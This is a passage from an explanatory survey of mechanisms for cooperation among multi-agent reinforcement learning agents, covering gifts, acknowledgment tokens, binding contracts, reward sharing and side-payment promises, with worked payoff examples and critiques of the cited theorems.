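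These gifts persisted, unlike those in Harvest. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the average share was still 0.35 in Cleanup, but only 0.07 in the Stag Hunt game, where the payoffs themselves can sustain cooperation. Cooperation thus lasted through long training with the gifts in place. Kong and colleagues did not withdraw the gifts, and under the update rule above, withdrawing them from both agents would again push the agents towards defection.

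The agents also could not give less, because the formula sets the share and learning does not change it. In the running example, an agent at 75 per cent cooperation that stopped giving would at first gain about 0.61 per round. But if its partner kept learning and giving, the partner would drift to constant defection, and the agent that stopped would eventually get 1 per round instead of 2.5. A learner that follows its immediate reward would stop giving anyway.

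### Thanking a partner, and being turned down

LASE agents need to see what everyone did. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) introduces MATE, a protocol without this requirement. Each agent checks only whether its own situation has got worse, and if it hasn't, the agent sends its neighbours an acknowledgment.

After every step, each agent checks whether it did at least as well as expected. In one version, it compares its reward with its average reward so far. In the other, it adds the estimated value of its new situation to its reward and compares the total with the estimated value of its old situation. An agent that did at least as well as expected sends a token of fixed size x to all its neighbours, which adds x to each neighbour's reward. Each neighbour then makes the same comparison with the token included in its reward. It replies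 with +x if it did at least as well as expected and −x if it did not, and this reply is added to the sender's reward.

The table works through one round for two agents that have both averaged 2 so far, with a token of 1.

| Own action, partner's action | Game payoff | Token from partner | Answer to own token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | none | −1 | 3 |
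| Cooperate, defect | 0 | +1 | none sent | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | none | none sent | 1 |

A defector that exploits a cooperator receives 4, which meets its standard, so it sends the cooperator a thank-you token. The token raises the cooperator's payoff only from 0 to 1, which is still below its standard, so the cooperator rejects it. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3, while cooperating with one yields 5. These totals describe one point in training, because the standard changes as the agents learn.

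The size of the token matters. With a token of 2, the exploited agent would reach its average and accept, and the defector would get a bonus instead of a penalty. Phan and colleagues warn that agents may learn to "bribe" the others if tokens are too large, and that small tokens may not motivate cooperation at all.

If a partner answers a token with a rejection, the sender's reward falls by x. An agent with several neighbours counts only the lowest answer, so a single rejection outweighs any number of acceptances. If a partner instead sends no tokens and no answers, it has no effect on the agent's reward, and the agent learns as it would without the protocol.

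Sending a token does not reduce the sender's reward unless the recipient rejects it. Accepted tokens create new reward, so only the game payoffs show whether the agents are better off. An agent that stopped sending tokens would lose no game payoff until its partner's behaviour changed. An agent could also ignore the answers it gets. In the table, it would then receive 4 against a cooperator whether it cooperated or defected, and would have no reason to cooperate.

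Phan and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in three social dilemmas, agents using the MATE protocol reached and maintained more cooperation than agents with one-way gifts or learned incentives. Kölle and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with their quantum-circuit learners, over 2,000 episodes of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents cooperated in more than 87 per cent of rounds when they used the version of MATE that accounts for future value. The version based on average reward produced only moderate cooperation. The agents kept learning while the protocol was in force, so the future-value version arguably passes the continued-learning test, but the experiment did not include a period without tokens.

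A fixed token value chosen at the start of training may not suit the agents later. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai argue in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* that it limits how well agents adapt when conditions change. In *MEDIATE* (2024), agents derive token values from changes in their own value estimates, so the values don't have to be chosen by hand. In two of its three variants, the agents also agree on a common value. In Kölle and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the tokens settled at about 0.7 and mutual cooperation at 73 to 83 per cent, a little below the rate for MATE with a fixed token of 1.

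### Leaving a key for someone else

Both methods change the rewards that agents learn from. A gift can also be an object that another agent needs, and the recipient may never know it was a gift. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) studies this case in a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if they open both doors within 150 steps. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it so that the other can use it. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so one that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent left it there or never touched it.

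An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so this is not a social dilemma. The difficulty is in connecting dropping the key with a reward that arrives late, and only if the other agent does its part.

The researchers tried nine learning algorithms, with ten runs of 10,000 episodes each. All nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Four of them (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN), which train agents through a combined estimate of the team's value, stopped dropping the key altogether. Two others, MAPPO and SAF, learned to open their own doors but then almost never dropped the key. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

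Telling each agent its own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient learners. They could remember dropping the key and link that act to the reward that followed. The order of events seems essential, because shuffling a record of the last eight actions brought success close to zero.

Even these learners succeeded inconsistently. The researchers attribute this to the shared reward, whose value to one agent shifts whenever the other changes its policy. They added a term to the policy gradient that estimates how the shared reward changes as the other agent learns. A simpler version, "self-correction", uses the agent's own policy in place of the other's. This is reasonable here because both agents have the same best policy, but it requires a reward that can be cleanly separated into individual and shared parts.

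In runs of 26,000 episodes, the learners reached fairly high success with or without a correction, and self-correction gave the steadiest results. The derivation rests on strong assumptions, including that the episode ended in success, so the experiments are stronger evidence. When the researchers reversed the sign of the correction term in one experiment, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. The term evidently affects the giving itself, as well as smoothing the learning.

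The self-correcting agents kept cooperating through long training. They would have lost the shared reward if they had stopped giving, and that reward is part of the task, not an added payment that could be withdrawn. Their success is therefore weak evidence about agents that would gain by keeping the key. It also depended on details of the setting. When the researchers randomized which agent moved first in each episode, policy-gradient learners that knew their last action almost never opened both doors.

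## How a binding contract changes the game

An agent that expects no later rounds has no reason to reward a partner that has already cooperated. Under a binding contract, agents agree on payments before they play, and the environment enforces those payments even if the payer no longer wants to make them. A contract can therefore sustain cooperation even in a game played only once.

### The contract and the stages of play

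*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen et al., 2022) adds contracts to a Markov game. For every state s and every combination of the agents' actions a, a contract specifies an amount tᵢ(s, a) that agent i receives, or pays if the amount is negative. It also sets a one-time payment that the agents make on signing, before play. Both kinds of payment sum to zero across the agents.

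The game then runs in three stages:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from the set that the designer allows, known as the contract space.
2. Each of the other agents accepts or rejects it.
3. If all of them accept, the agents make the signing payment and play the original game, in which agent i now earns rᵢ + tᵢ(s, a) at each step instead of rᵢ. If any agent rejects, they play the original game with its original rewards.

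Agents that sign a contract can still take any action they could take before. The contract's transfers sum to zero across the group, so total welfare rises only if the agents behave differently.

An agent that rejects a contract loses only the deal. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, make a similar assumption in an economic model where players can commit to actions only by unanimous agreement. If any player disagrees, they all play a default game, each in its own interest. Without this assumption, an agent that could commit to punishing a refusal might force the others to accept terms that left them worse off than having no contract.

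### A fine for defecting

Suppose a contract in the running example requires any agent that defects to pay the other 1.5, with no payment on signing. Christoffersen and colleagues use the same fine in a Prisoner's Dilemma that has different payoffs but the same greed and fear, both 1.

| Own action, partner's action | Game payoff | Net transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
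| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. If both agents defect, their fines cancel, but each would still gain by switching to cooperation, because it would stop paying its own fine and still receive its partner's.

With a fine of f, an agent facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 4 − f by defecting. Facing a defector, it earns f by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating earns f − 1 more in both cases, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. In other two-player games, the fine has to exceed both greed and fear. The fine of 1.5 is therefore also enough in the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt introduced earlier, where neither quantity is above 1.

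Neither agent pays the fine when both cooperate. Each earns 3, compared with 1 when both defect without a contract, so each gains 2 by signing.

The fine also reverses the direction of learning. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, agent 1's expected reward is

V₁ = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂ + f(p₁ − p₂),

and its slope in p₁ is f − 1. With a fine of 1.5 the slope is +0.5 instead of −1. After one update, the one-parameter learners that start with an even chance of cooperating rise to 0.531 instead of falling to 0.438, and they keep rising for as long as the contract applies. This simple contract therefore passes both the equilibrium test and, for these learners, the continued-learning test. The slope returns to −1 as soon as the agents play without it.

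### Why the proposer wants the best outcome for everyone

Christoffersen and colleagues prove much more generally that, in any fully observed Markov game with a rich enough contract space, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises welfare. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) state the result in the same form in the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The idea behind the proof is that the proposer can claim the whole gain from cooperation, and so has a reason to make it as large as possible.

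Let dᵢ be agent i's return in the equilibrium the agents play after a rejection, and let W* be the highest welfare the game allows. In the running example, each dᵢ is 1 and W* is 6.

An upper bound on the proposer's return comes from the other agents' right to refuse. Agent j can get dⱼ by rejecting, so it never accepts less. The agents together can't earn more than W*. The proposer's return is therefore at most

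W* − (sum of the other agents' dⱼ),

which is 5 in the running example.

The proposer can reach this bound with a two-part contract. The first part fines any agent that departs from the welfare-maximising action in any state, and divides the fine among the other agents. If the fine is large enough, all agents comply. For an episode of fixed length, one can show this by working backwards from the last step. If everyone will comply later whatever happens now, an agent that deviates now pays the fine and gains at most the difference between the best and worst returns possible in the game, so a fine above that difference deters it.

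The other part is the signing payment, which the proposer sets so that each other agent j ends up with exactly dⱼ. In the running example, agent 2 earns 3 under the fine and pays 2 on signing, so it ends up with 1 and agent 1 ends up with 5.

An agent that gets dⱼ whether it accepts or rejects is indifferent, so it might reject. The proposer can make accepting strictly better by offering each other agent dⱼ + ε, for some small ε > 0. With N agents, this leaves the proposer (N − 1)ε short of its bound. Since ε can be as small as the proposer likes, the proposer must get the full bound in equilibrium. Otherwise, some small ε would let it do better. Indifferent agents must therefore accept in equilibrium. If they refused, the proposer would have no best offer, because it could always gain by halving ε.

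The theorem follows because the proposer gets total welfare minus what the others receive, and each other agent j receives at least dⱼ. The proposer can reach its bound only if welfare is W*, so no equilibrium has lower welfare.

The argument uses a single set of default returns, dᵢ, which assumes that the agents' play after a rejection doesn't depend on what they rejected. Suppose that in Chicken, agent 1 defects and earns 4 if it proposes nothing, but agent 2 defects and earns 4 if it rejects a contract from agent 1. Agent 2 then accepts only if it receives at least 4 of the available 6. That would leave agent 1 with at most 2, so it proposes nothing and welfare stays at 5. This can't happen if the agents' policies depend only on the current state of the game and the state doesn't record rejected offers.

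### When each agent rejects because another does

The treatment of indifference works for two agents because only one agent responds to the offer, and its answer alone decides whether the contract takes effect. With more agents, each agent's answer matters only if everyone else accepts.

In a three-agent version of the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises each of the other two agents' payoffs by 1.5. Each agent earns 3 if all three cooperate and 1 if all three defect. Agent 1 proposes a contract that fines any defector 1.5 and shares the fine between the other two agents. Agents 2 and 3 decide at the same time whether to accept. The table shows agent 2's return, assuming that everyone cooperates under the contract and defects without it.

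| | Agent 3 accepts | Agent 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 accepts | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 rejects | 1 | 1 |

If agent 3 rejects, agent 2 gets 1 whatever it does, so rejecting is a best response. The same is true for agent 3 if agent 2 rejects. Mutual rejection is therefore a Nash equilibrium of this stage. Subgame perfection does not exclude it, because the agents answer simultaneously and neither can respond to the other's acceptance. A better offer would not remove this equilibrium either. If agent 1 raised agent 2's return under the contract from 3 to 4, only the top-left entry of the table would change.

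The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* covers an agent that is indifferent between the contract and the original game, but not one that prefers the contract and rejects it because another agent will. If three or more agents reject every proposal and play the original game, they are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium that can have low welfare. The paper's claim about all subgame-perfect equilibria therefore needs a further condition when two or more agents respond to a proposal simultaneously. Tewolde and colleagues observe that refusing every contract remains subgame perfect in their own mechanism, which points to the same problem.

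One remedy is for the agents to answer in turn. If agent 2 has accepted, agent 3 gets a payoff of 3 by accepting and 1 by rejecting, so it accepts. Agent 2 foresees this and accepts too. The same reasoning works backwards from the last agent for any number of agents, as long as the contract leaves each of them at least slightly better off. Another remedy is to exclude weakly dominated choices, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. This rules out rejecting a contract that would benefit the agent, because accepting is strictly better if there is even a small chance that the others accept by mistake.

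*Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) finds that timing also matters in networks where players contract with those they are linked to and cannot dictate the terms of contracts between others. Efficient equilibria exist in these networks when players can form or revise their contracts in sequence. Watson asks only whether at least one equilibrium is efficient, not whether all are.

Mutual rejection delays learning agents more than it traps them. In the three-agent example, the slope of agent 2's return with respect to its own probability of accepting is twice the probability that agent 3 accepts. This is never negative, so agents that sometimes accept by chance drift towards accepting. However, the drift can be very slow. With ten agents, nine have to answer each proposal, and any one answer is decisive only when the other eight all accept. If each agent accepts half the time, this happens on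 average once in 256 proposals. The drift also depends on the agents having learned to cooperate under the contract, since until then they gain little by accepting it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Full observation ensures that every agent can work out what a contract is worth. Suppose that agent 2 in the running example gets 2.5 from mutual defection with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, and that only agent 2 knows which. Agent 1 can offer a contract that leaves agent 2 with 2.5, which agent 2 always accepts, and keep 3.5. Or it can offer one that leaves agent 2 with 1. Agent 1 then gets 5 if agent 2 accepts and 1 from mutual defection if agent 2 refuses, an average of 4.2. The second offer gives agent 1 more on average, so one time in five the agents fail to sign a contract that could have benefited both.

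Haupt and colleagues extend the analysis to partial observation and show that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, which gives a designer a reason to allow more kinds of contract. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem for fully observed games, since welfare can rise with each addition and still fall short of the maximum.

The contract space must include a contract that describes the best behaviour in each state and attaches large enough payments to it. In the running example, a single fine is enough. Welfare is lower if the contract cannot distinguish states that call for different actions. Suppose an agent can clean a river at a cost of 1 when it is dirty and 0.5 when it is already clean. Cleaning gives the others 3 in total if the river was dirty and nothing otherwise. Payments can depend on whether the agent cleaned, but not on whether the river was dirty. Any payment large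 enough to get a dirty river cleaned also leads the agent to clean a river that is already clean. If the two states are equally likely, the average gain in welfare is 0.75, compared with 1 under a contract that could tell them apart.

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) generalise this problem. They divide the possible states into cells and assume that a mechanism can distinguish between cells but not between states within a cell. They call a cell "incontractible" if no single combination of actions maximises welfare in all its states. They prove that self-interested agents lose welfare on average under every mechanism, even if they always play the best available equilibrium.

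The proof also relies heavily on the assumption that, under every mechanism, there is a positive probability of a state where no welfare-maximising combination of actions is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the important question is how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues say that it fails if contracts can distinguish everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they regard complete contracts as unrealistic. Their result is compatible with the contract theorem because the two apply to different contract spaces.

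A contract's transfers must also depend on which agent deviated. Suppose that in the running example they depend only on whether both agents cooperated. If either agent defects, the contract can transfer reward from one agent to the other, but it can't take reward from both, because transfers sum to zero. To deter agent 1 from defecting, it must take more than 1 from agent 1 whenever either agent defects. Agent 2 receives that amount, which gives agent 2 a further reason to defect. No zero-sum contract of this kind therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

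Watson gives an example of this problem in an appendix, for groups of three or more players. The enforcer can tell whether everyone complied, but not who didn't. Some contracts would support efficient production, but no procedure for making contracts gives the players an equilibrium in which they ever produce efficiently.

Contracts that depend on the state and on everyone's actions meet this condition automatically, as long as the actions capture everything that matters. In an example from Huang and colleagues, two firms' AI agents develop software together. A contract can rule out contributing nothing, but if it cannot depend on effort, each agent may still contribute as little as the terms allow.

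The theorem also assumes a single proposer, which benefits from raising total welfare because it can claim the whole gain. This may not hold with several proposers, and *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives a counterexample with two.

### Who gets the gain from cooperation

The feature of the proof that secures the highest welfare can also divide it very unequally. The proposer makes a single offer, and the other agents can only accept it or return to the original game. In the running example, agent 1 can therefore take all 4 units of the gain and finish with 5, while agent 2 finishes with 1, the same as from mutual defection. In the three-agent version, the proposer gets 7 of the 9 units, and each of the others gets 1.

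The proposer's share also depends on what would happen without a contract. In Chicken, if agent 1 would otherwise defect while agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 would get 4 without a contract and can get 5 by proposing one. If agent 2 would defect instead, agent 1 must leave agent 2 with 4 and gets only 2. Total welfare under the contract is 6 in both cases.

A proposer that takes the whole gain could make the agreement fragile while agents are learning. If agent 2 in the running example has to transfer s to the proposer on signing, it gets 3 − s by accepting and 1 by rejecting, so the slope of its expected return with respect to its probability of accepting is 2 − s. At s = 2 the slope is zero, so agent 2 has no incentive to keep signing, and any noise in its learning can lead it to refuse. A proposer that asked for 1 would earn 4 instead of 5, but agent 2 would have a clear reason to accept.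 The theorem doesn't cover this because it describes what agents do in equilibrium, not how reliably learning keeps them there.

One obvious way to reduce the inequality is to limit transfers, which *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* also discusses. Limiting only the signing payment would achieve little, because the proposer could add the same charge to the payments during play. Suppose instead that no agent in the running example can pay more than c in total. To keep agent 2 cooperating, the contract must charge it at least 1 more for defecting than for cooperating, so it can charge agent 2 at most c − 1 when both cooperate. With a limit of 1.5, the proposer can take 0.5, and the agents finish with 3.5 and 2.5. With a limit of 3, the proposer can take the full 2.

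A limit slightly above 1 therefore preserves full cooperation and an almost equal division. Below 1, no contract can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. A simple fine would then leave both agents defecting, with a welfare of 2 instead of 6. To choose a good limit, the designer must know roughly how much the agents gain by defecting.

Limits on transfers can also prevent agents from compensating one another. In Cleanup, the group may do best if one agent spends most of its time cleaning the river while the others eat. Suppose in a two-agent version the eater earns 10 and the cleaner 0, and each would earn 1 without a contract. The cleaner accepts only if it receives at least 1, and an equal split would require a transfer of 5. A limit below 1 would block the agreement, and any limit below 5 would leave the cleaner with less than the eater.

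### Contracts that bind actions

A contract can also bind agents to specific actions. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two agents could agree on an action for each to take, and the environment then made them take those actions. The agents learned to use these contracts to trust a potential ally, which they had failed to do with reinforcement learning alone.

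These were zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is always a loss to others. Every outcome has the same total welfare, so a contract that all agents must accept creates no gain for them to share. An alliance contract needs the consent of only two agents and can benefit them at a third agent's expense. The experiment shows that binding agreements can make agents trust each other, but not that they raise the welfare of the whole group.

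In the running example, a contract that binds both agents to cooperate gives each of them 3. Defecting is no longer possible, so nobody has to work out how large a fine would deter it. But someone has to specify the actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that an agent may have to decide which contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every state, and may bear a cost each time it enters one. It uses agreements that only transfer reward, arguing that required behaviour can be harder to specify or enforce. The alliance paper also says that agreements on individual actions are probably too detailed, and suggests contracts about broader features of the environment.

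In its most general form, a contract on rewards lists a payment for every state and combination of actions. A simpler contract, such as a fine for defecting, requires only one number and a way to recognise defection. In Harvest or Cleanup, defection can be difficult to recognise.

Contracts on rewards are also more flexible, because an agent can break the terms and pay a fine. In the running example, defecting reduces the partner's reward by 3. With a fine of 3, an agent defects only if it gains more than 3, which is when defecting raises total welfare. If a rare opportunity let it earn 9 by defecting on a cooperator, it would take the 9 and pay the 3, and its partner would be no worse off than under mutual cooperation. A contract that bound both agents to cooperate would miss this opportunity unless its terms provided for it. A fine of 1.5 is enough to secure cooperation in ordinary rounds,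 but an agent would then also defect for a gain of 2, even though its partner would lose 3.

The two kinds of contract also affect learning differently. Under a fine, an agent chooses its own actions and learns that cooperating earns more reward. Under a contract that dictates its action, its probability of cooperating has no effect on its reward, so a one-parameter learner has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. When such a contract ends, the agent resumes its earlier policy. An agent that had learned under a fine would start out cooperating after the fine ended, then drift back towards defection.

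## How much must be promised, and who may promise it

If defection is too hard to recognise for a fine to work, agents can instead commit to sharing a fixed fraction of all the reward they earn. The payments then depend only on rewards, and each agent gains when the others do well.

### The largest share an agent can keep

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how much reward agents must share to resolve a social dilemma. Under reward exchange, every agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and splits the rest equally. The game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still in every agent's interest, so a level near 1 means that a little sharing is enough.

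In the running example, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. The agent bears only s of the loss and receives 1 − s of the gain, so its total changes by

3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s.

Cooperation is therefore dominant when each agent keeps less than three quarters of its reward, and at exactly three quarters an agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

| Own action, partner's action | Game payoff | Total if each keeps 3/4 | Total if each keeps 1/2 |
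|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the one-parameter learners, 3 − 4s is also the slope of an agent's expected reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating. Any s below 0.75 therefore passes both the equilibrium test and the continued-learning test. But the slope is only 0.2 at s = 0.7, compared with 1 at s = 0.5, so agents that keep almost as much as the threshold allows learn to cooperate slowly.

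The level is two thirds in both Chicken and Stag Hunt. In each game, an agent tempted to defect would lose 1 from its own reward by cooperating and add 2 to its partner's. In Stag Hunt, sharing makes cooperation dominant, so the outcome no longer depends on where the learners start.

An agent may still decline to share. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it with 3.

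### Larger groups and unequal agents

In a larger group, each agent receives a smaller part of the benefit it creates. Suppose cooperating still costs an agent 1 and gives the others 3 in total. With n agents, the cooperator gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1), and the self-interest level is 3/(n + 2). Each agent can keep 60 per cent of its reward in a group of three, 25 per cent in a group of ten, and less than 3 per cent in a group of a hundred.

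Agents can sometimes keep more of their rewards by choosing whom to pay. Willis and colleagues consider a ring in which each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If each agent pays only the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, all agents can keep three quarters of their rewards, however large the ring is. If every agent affects all the others equally, choosing recipients does not help. In an intermediate case, where influence halves with each step around a circle, agents need to pay only their two nearest neighbours and can always keep at least three sevenths.

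A linear program finds the best pattern of shares for any game with a payoff table, but the number of conditions it must check grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Willis and colleagues' tests, solving time rose from 0.02 seconds with eight agents to 86 seconds with seventeen.

One well-connected agent can limit how much of their own reward all the agents can keep. In a game called Tycoon, one agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, who do not play among themselves. With ten agents, the tycoon can keep a quarter of its reward and give each of its nine partners a twelfth. That twelfth is enough to keep a partner cooperating only if the partner keeps no more than a quarter of its own reward. The partner needs to give only a twelfth to the tycoon, but it must also give away the remaining two thirds, because keeping it would make defection attractive again.

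The same problem affects fairness. Willis and colleagues triple one agent's payoffs in the running example, so that mutual cooperation gives agent 1 a payoff of 9 and agent 2 a payoff of 3. They also reduce one payoff slightly so that cooperation always raises welfare. Agent 1 can keep half of its reward and needs to give agent 2 only an eighteenth. If agent 2 receives the rest as well, both finish with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest that a third party could instead hold the rest and distribute it only to agents that cooperated, which could leave them with 8 and 4. But the third party would have to recognise cooperation, which sharing was supposed to make unnecessary.

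Equal sharing can also fail when the best outcome requires similar agents to act differently. In one three-agent game, welfare is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. Equal shares can make each of these outcomes an equilibrium, but they cannot determine which agent defects. Unequal shares can make one of these outcomes dominant, but each agent then keeps only three elevenths of its own reward.

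### Sharing in Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest and Cleanup have no payoff table, so the self-interest level can't be calculated from one. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained independent learners without sharing, adding agents one at a time up to seven. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples.

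The researchers then lowered s in stages of 9,000 episodes, with five runs per game. They looked for the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. In Harvest, total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent, so the estimate lies between those two values. In Cleanup, the estimate lies between 25 and 29 per cent, but it is less certain because total reward differed by only about a tenth between the two settings.

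Sharing changed the division of labour in Cleanup. Before training with sharing, three agents in one recorded run cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to eat. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time and ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

The agents started this stage with selfish policies, so they had to learn to cooperate, not just continue cooperating as they learned. This is strong evidence on the continued-learning test. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. This suggests that the outcome just above that level depends on the agents' starting policies. The researchers did not test what happened when sharing stopped.

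In a third game, sharing slightly reduced total reward. Agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only themselves or mushrooms that rewarded everyone, and whichever kind they ate grew back in greater numbers. Even a selfish agent therefore benefited in the long run from eating the kind that rewarded everyone. Agents trained together from the start had failed to learn this, so low welfare in this game resulted from a learning problem rather than a conflict of interest.

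### When both agents can promise payments

A sharing agreement needs everyone's consent because everyone gives something up. An agent that only promises to pay others might not need their consent, but such promises do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even when the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) find this in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, where players make binding offers of payment before a game, with amounts that depend on what the players then do.

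The problem is easiest to see if the temptation payoff in the running example is 5 instead of 4, which makes greed 2 and leaves fear at 1. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 3. A lone defector earns 5 but pays 2.5, which leaves it with 2.5. Cooperation is therefore dominant, as it would be under a contract with a fine of 2.5.

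Agent 1 can gain by changing its promise while agent 2's stays the same. Agent 1 now offers agent 2 a payment of 1.1 if agent 2 cooperates while agent 1 defects, and 3 whenever agent 1 cooperates. Each entry below gives agent 1's total, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2.5, 3.5 | −0.5, 5.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Defection is now dominant for agent 1, and agent 2 does best by cooperating. Agent 1 earns 3.9 instead of 3, agent 2 earns 1.1, and welfare falls from 6 to 5. Agent 1's promise to pay 3 if it cooperates commits it to defecting, so it never has to make the payment. Agent 2 could make the same change. If both did, both would defect and earn 1.

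*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a similar example in a version of Chicken. One player commits itself to driving straight by promising to pay 20 if it swerves while the other drives straight. Its payoff rises from 1 to 2, but welfare falls from 3 to 2.

These examples help explain why the single-proposer theorem does not extend to two agents that can each bind themselves. A single proposer needs to leave the other agent no more than its default return, because the other agent can refuse the contract but cannot change the game. When both can make promises, each can secure nearly 4 in the example with a temptation of 5. An agent does this by promising to hand back whatever the other would pay it in each outcome, and adding the two offers above. But a total welfare of 6 is too small for both agents to receive nearly 4, so if payments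 are unlimited, no pair of promises is stable unless the agents randomise over what they promise.

In general, an agent that pays its partner to accept being exploited earns the temptation payoff minus the partner's fear. This is more than the reward for mutual cooperation whenever greed exceeds fear. In the original running example the two are equal, so the deviation earns just under 3, slightly less than mutual cooperation. If each agent promises 1.5, either can cut its promise to slightly over 1, keep its partner cooperating and gain almost 0.5. Once both have done so, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its promise again, and cooperation earns hardly more than defection. With promises of 1.01, the slope towards cooperation is 0.01, a hundredth as strong as the original slope towards defection.

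### Promises that the other agent can refuse

One fix is to let agents refuse payments. In the example with a temptation of 5, agent 2 could then refuse agent 1's new offers. Agent 2's own promise to pay 2.5 for cooperation would still stand, so agent 1 would cooperate while agent 2 defected, and each would earn 2.5. Agent 2 prefers this to the 1.1 it would earn by accepting. Agent 1 would have earned 3 by keeping its original promise, so the right to refuse can deter it from deviating.

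Geffner and colleagues also consider a broader right that lets any player cancel all the promises and return everyone to the original game. They show that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can then achieve the highest welfare and divide it in any way that leaves every player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

The threat that supports such an equilibrium can be weak. After agent 1's new offers, agent 2 would earn 1.1 by accepting and 1 if anyone cancelled. It is therefore willing to cancel only if it expects agent 1 to cancel too, because its own vote then makes no difference. Geffner and colleagues object on more practical grounds that agents usually can't nullify one another's binding contracts.

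*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes of a certain type are more often equilibria when two players take turns making binding offers than when they make them at the same time.

### Building up promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues' main proposal needs no right to cancel. It limits how much a player can promise at once:

1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes it chooses, up to a small cap per outcome. It can promise to pay other players or to destroy some of its own reward.
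2. The promises become public and binding, and add to those from earlier rounds.
3. Each player votes on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step.
4. Otherwise, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

The guarantee requires an equilibrium of the original game that survives small changes to the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues prove that if a division of the highest possible welfare gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some positive cap the procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division. Unlike in the single-proposer theorem, the whole gain does not go to one agent.

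In the example with a temptation of 5, a cap of 0.5 is small enough. In each round, both agents promise to destroy another 0.5 of their own reward if they defect on a cooperator. After five rounds, a lone defector would earn 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The agents then stop adding promises and cooperate, so neither destroys any reward.

If either agent makes a different promise or stops early, both end the procedure and defect. An agent could escape this punishment only by paying its partner more than 1 to cooperate with a defector, but the cap allows only 0.5 before the procedure ends. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium after any single deviation, and the deviator earns at most 1.

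The guarantee can fail if even a tiny promise destroys the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues give a game in which two players earn 5 each in equilibrium, but either would do just as well by switching to another action. However small the cap on promises, one player can promise enough to break the tie and move play to an outcome that gives that player at least 9 and the other 2.

A smaller cap also means more rounds. The proof does not guarantee that players will find the cooperative equilibrium, since in the example above, stopping immediately and defecting is also an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a default division, such as an equal split, and argue that players tend to avoid bad outcomes when their incentives align. This does not establish whether independent learners would do so.

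### Payments between agents that are learning

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), agents learn how to act, while their users decide what the agents pay one another. Each user chooses a policy that sets what their agent pays the others after each combination of actions, up to a large cap. The policies stay fixed while the agents play many rounds. Each user seeks the highest long-run average reward after payments.

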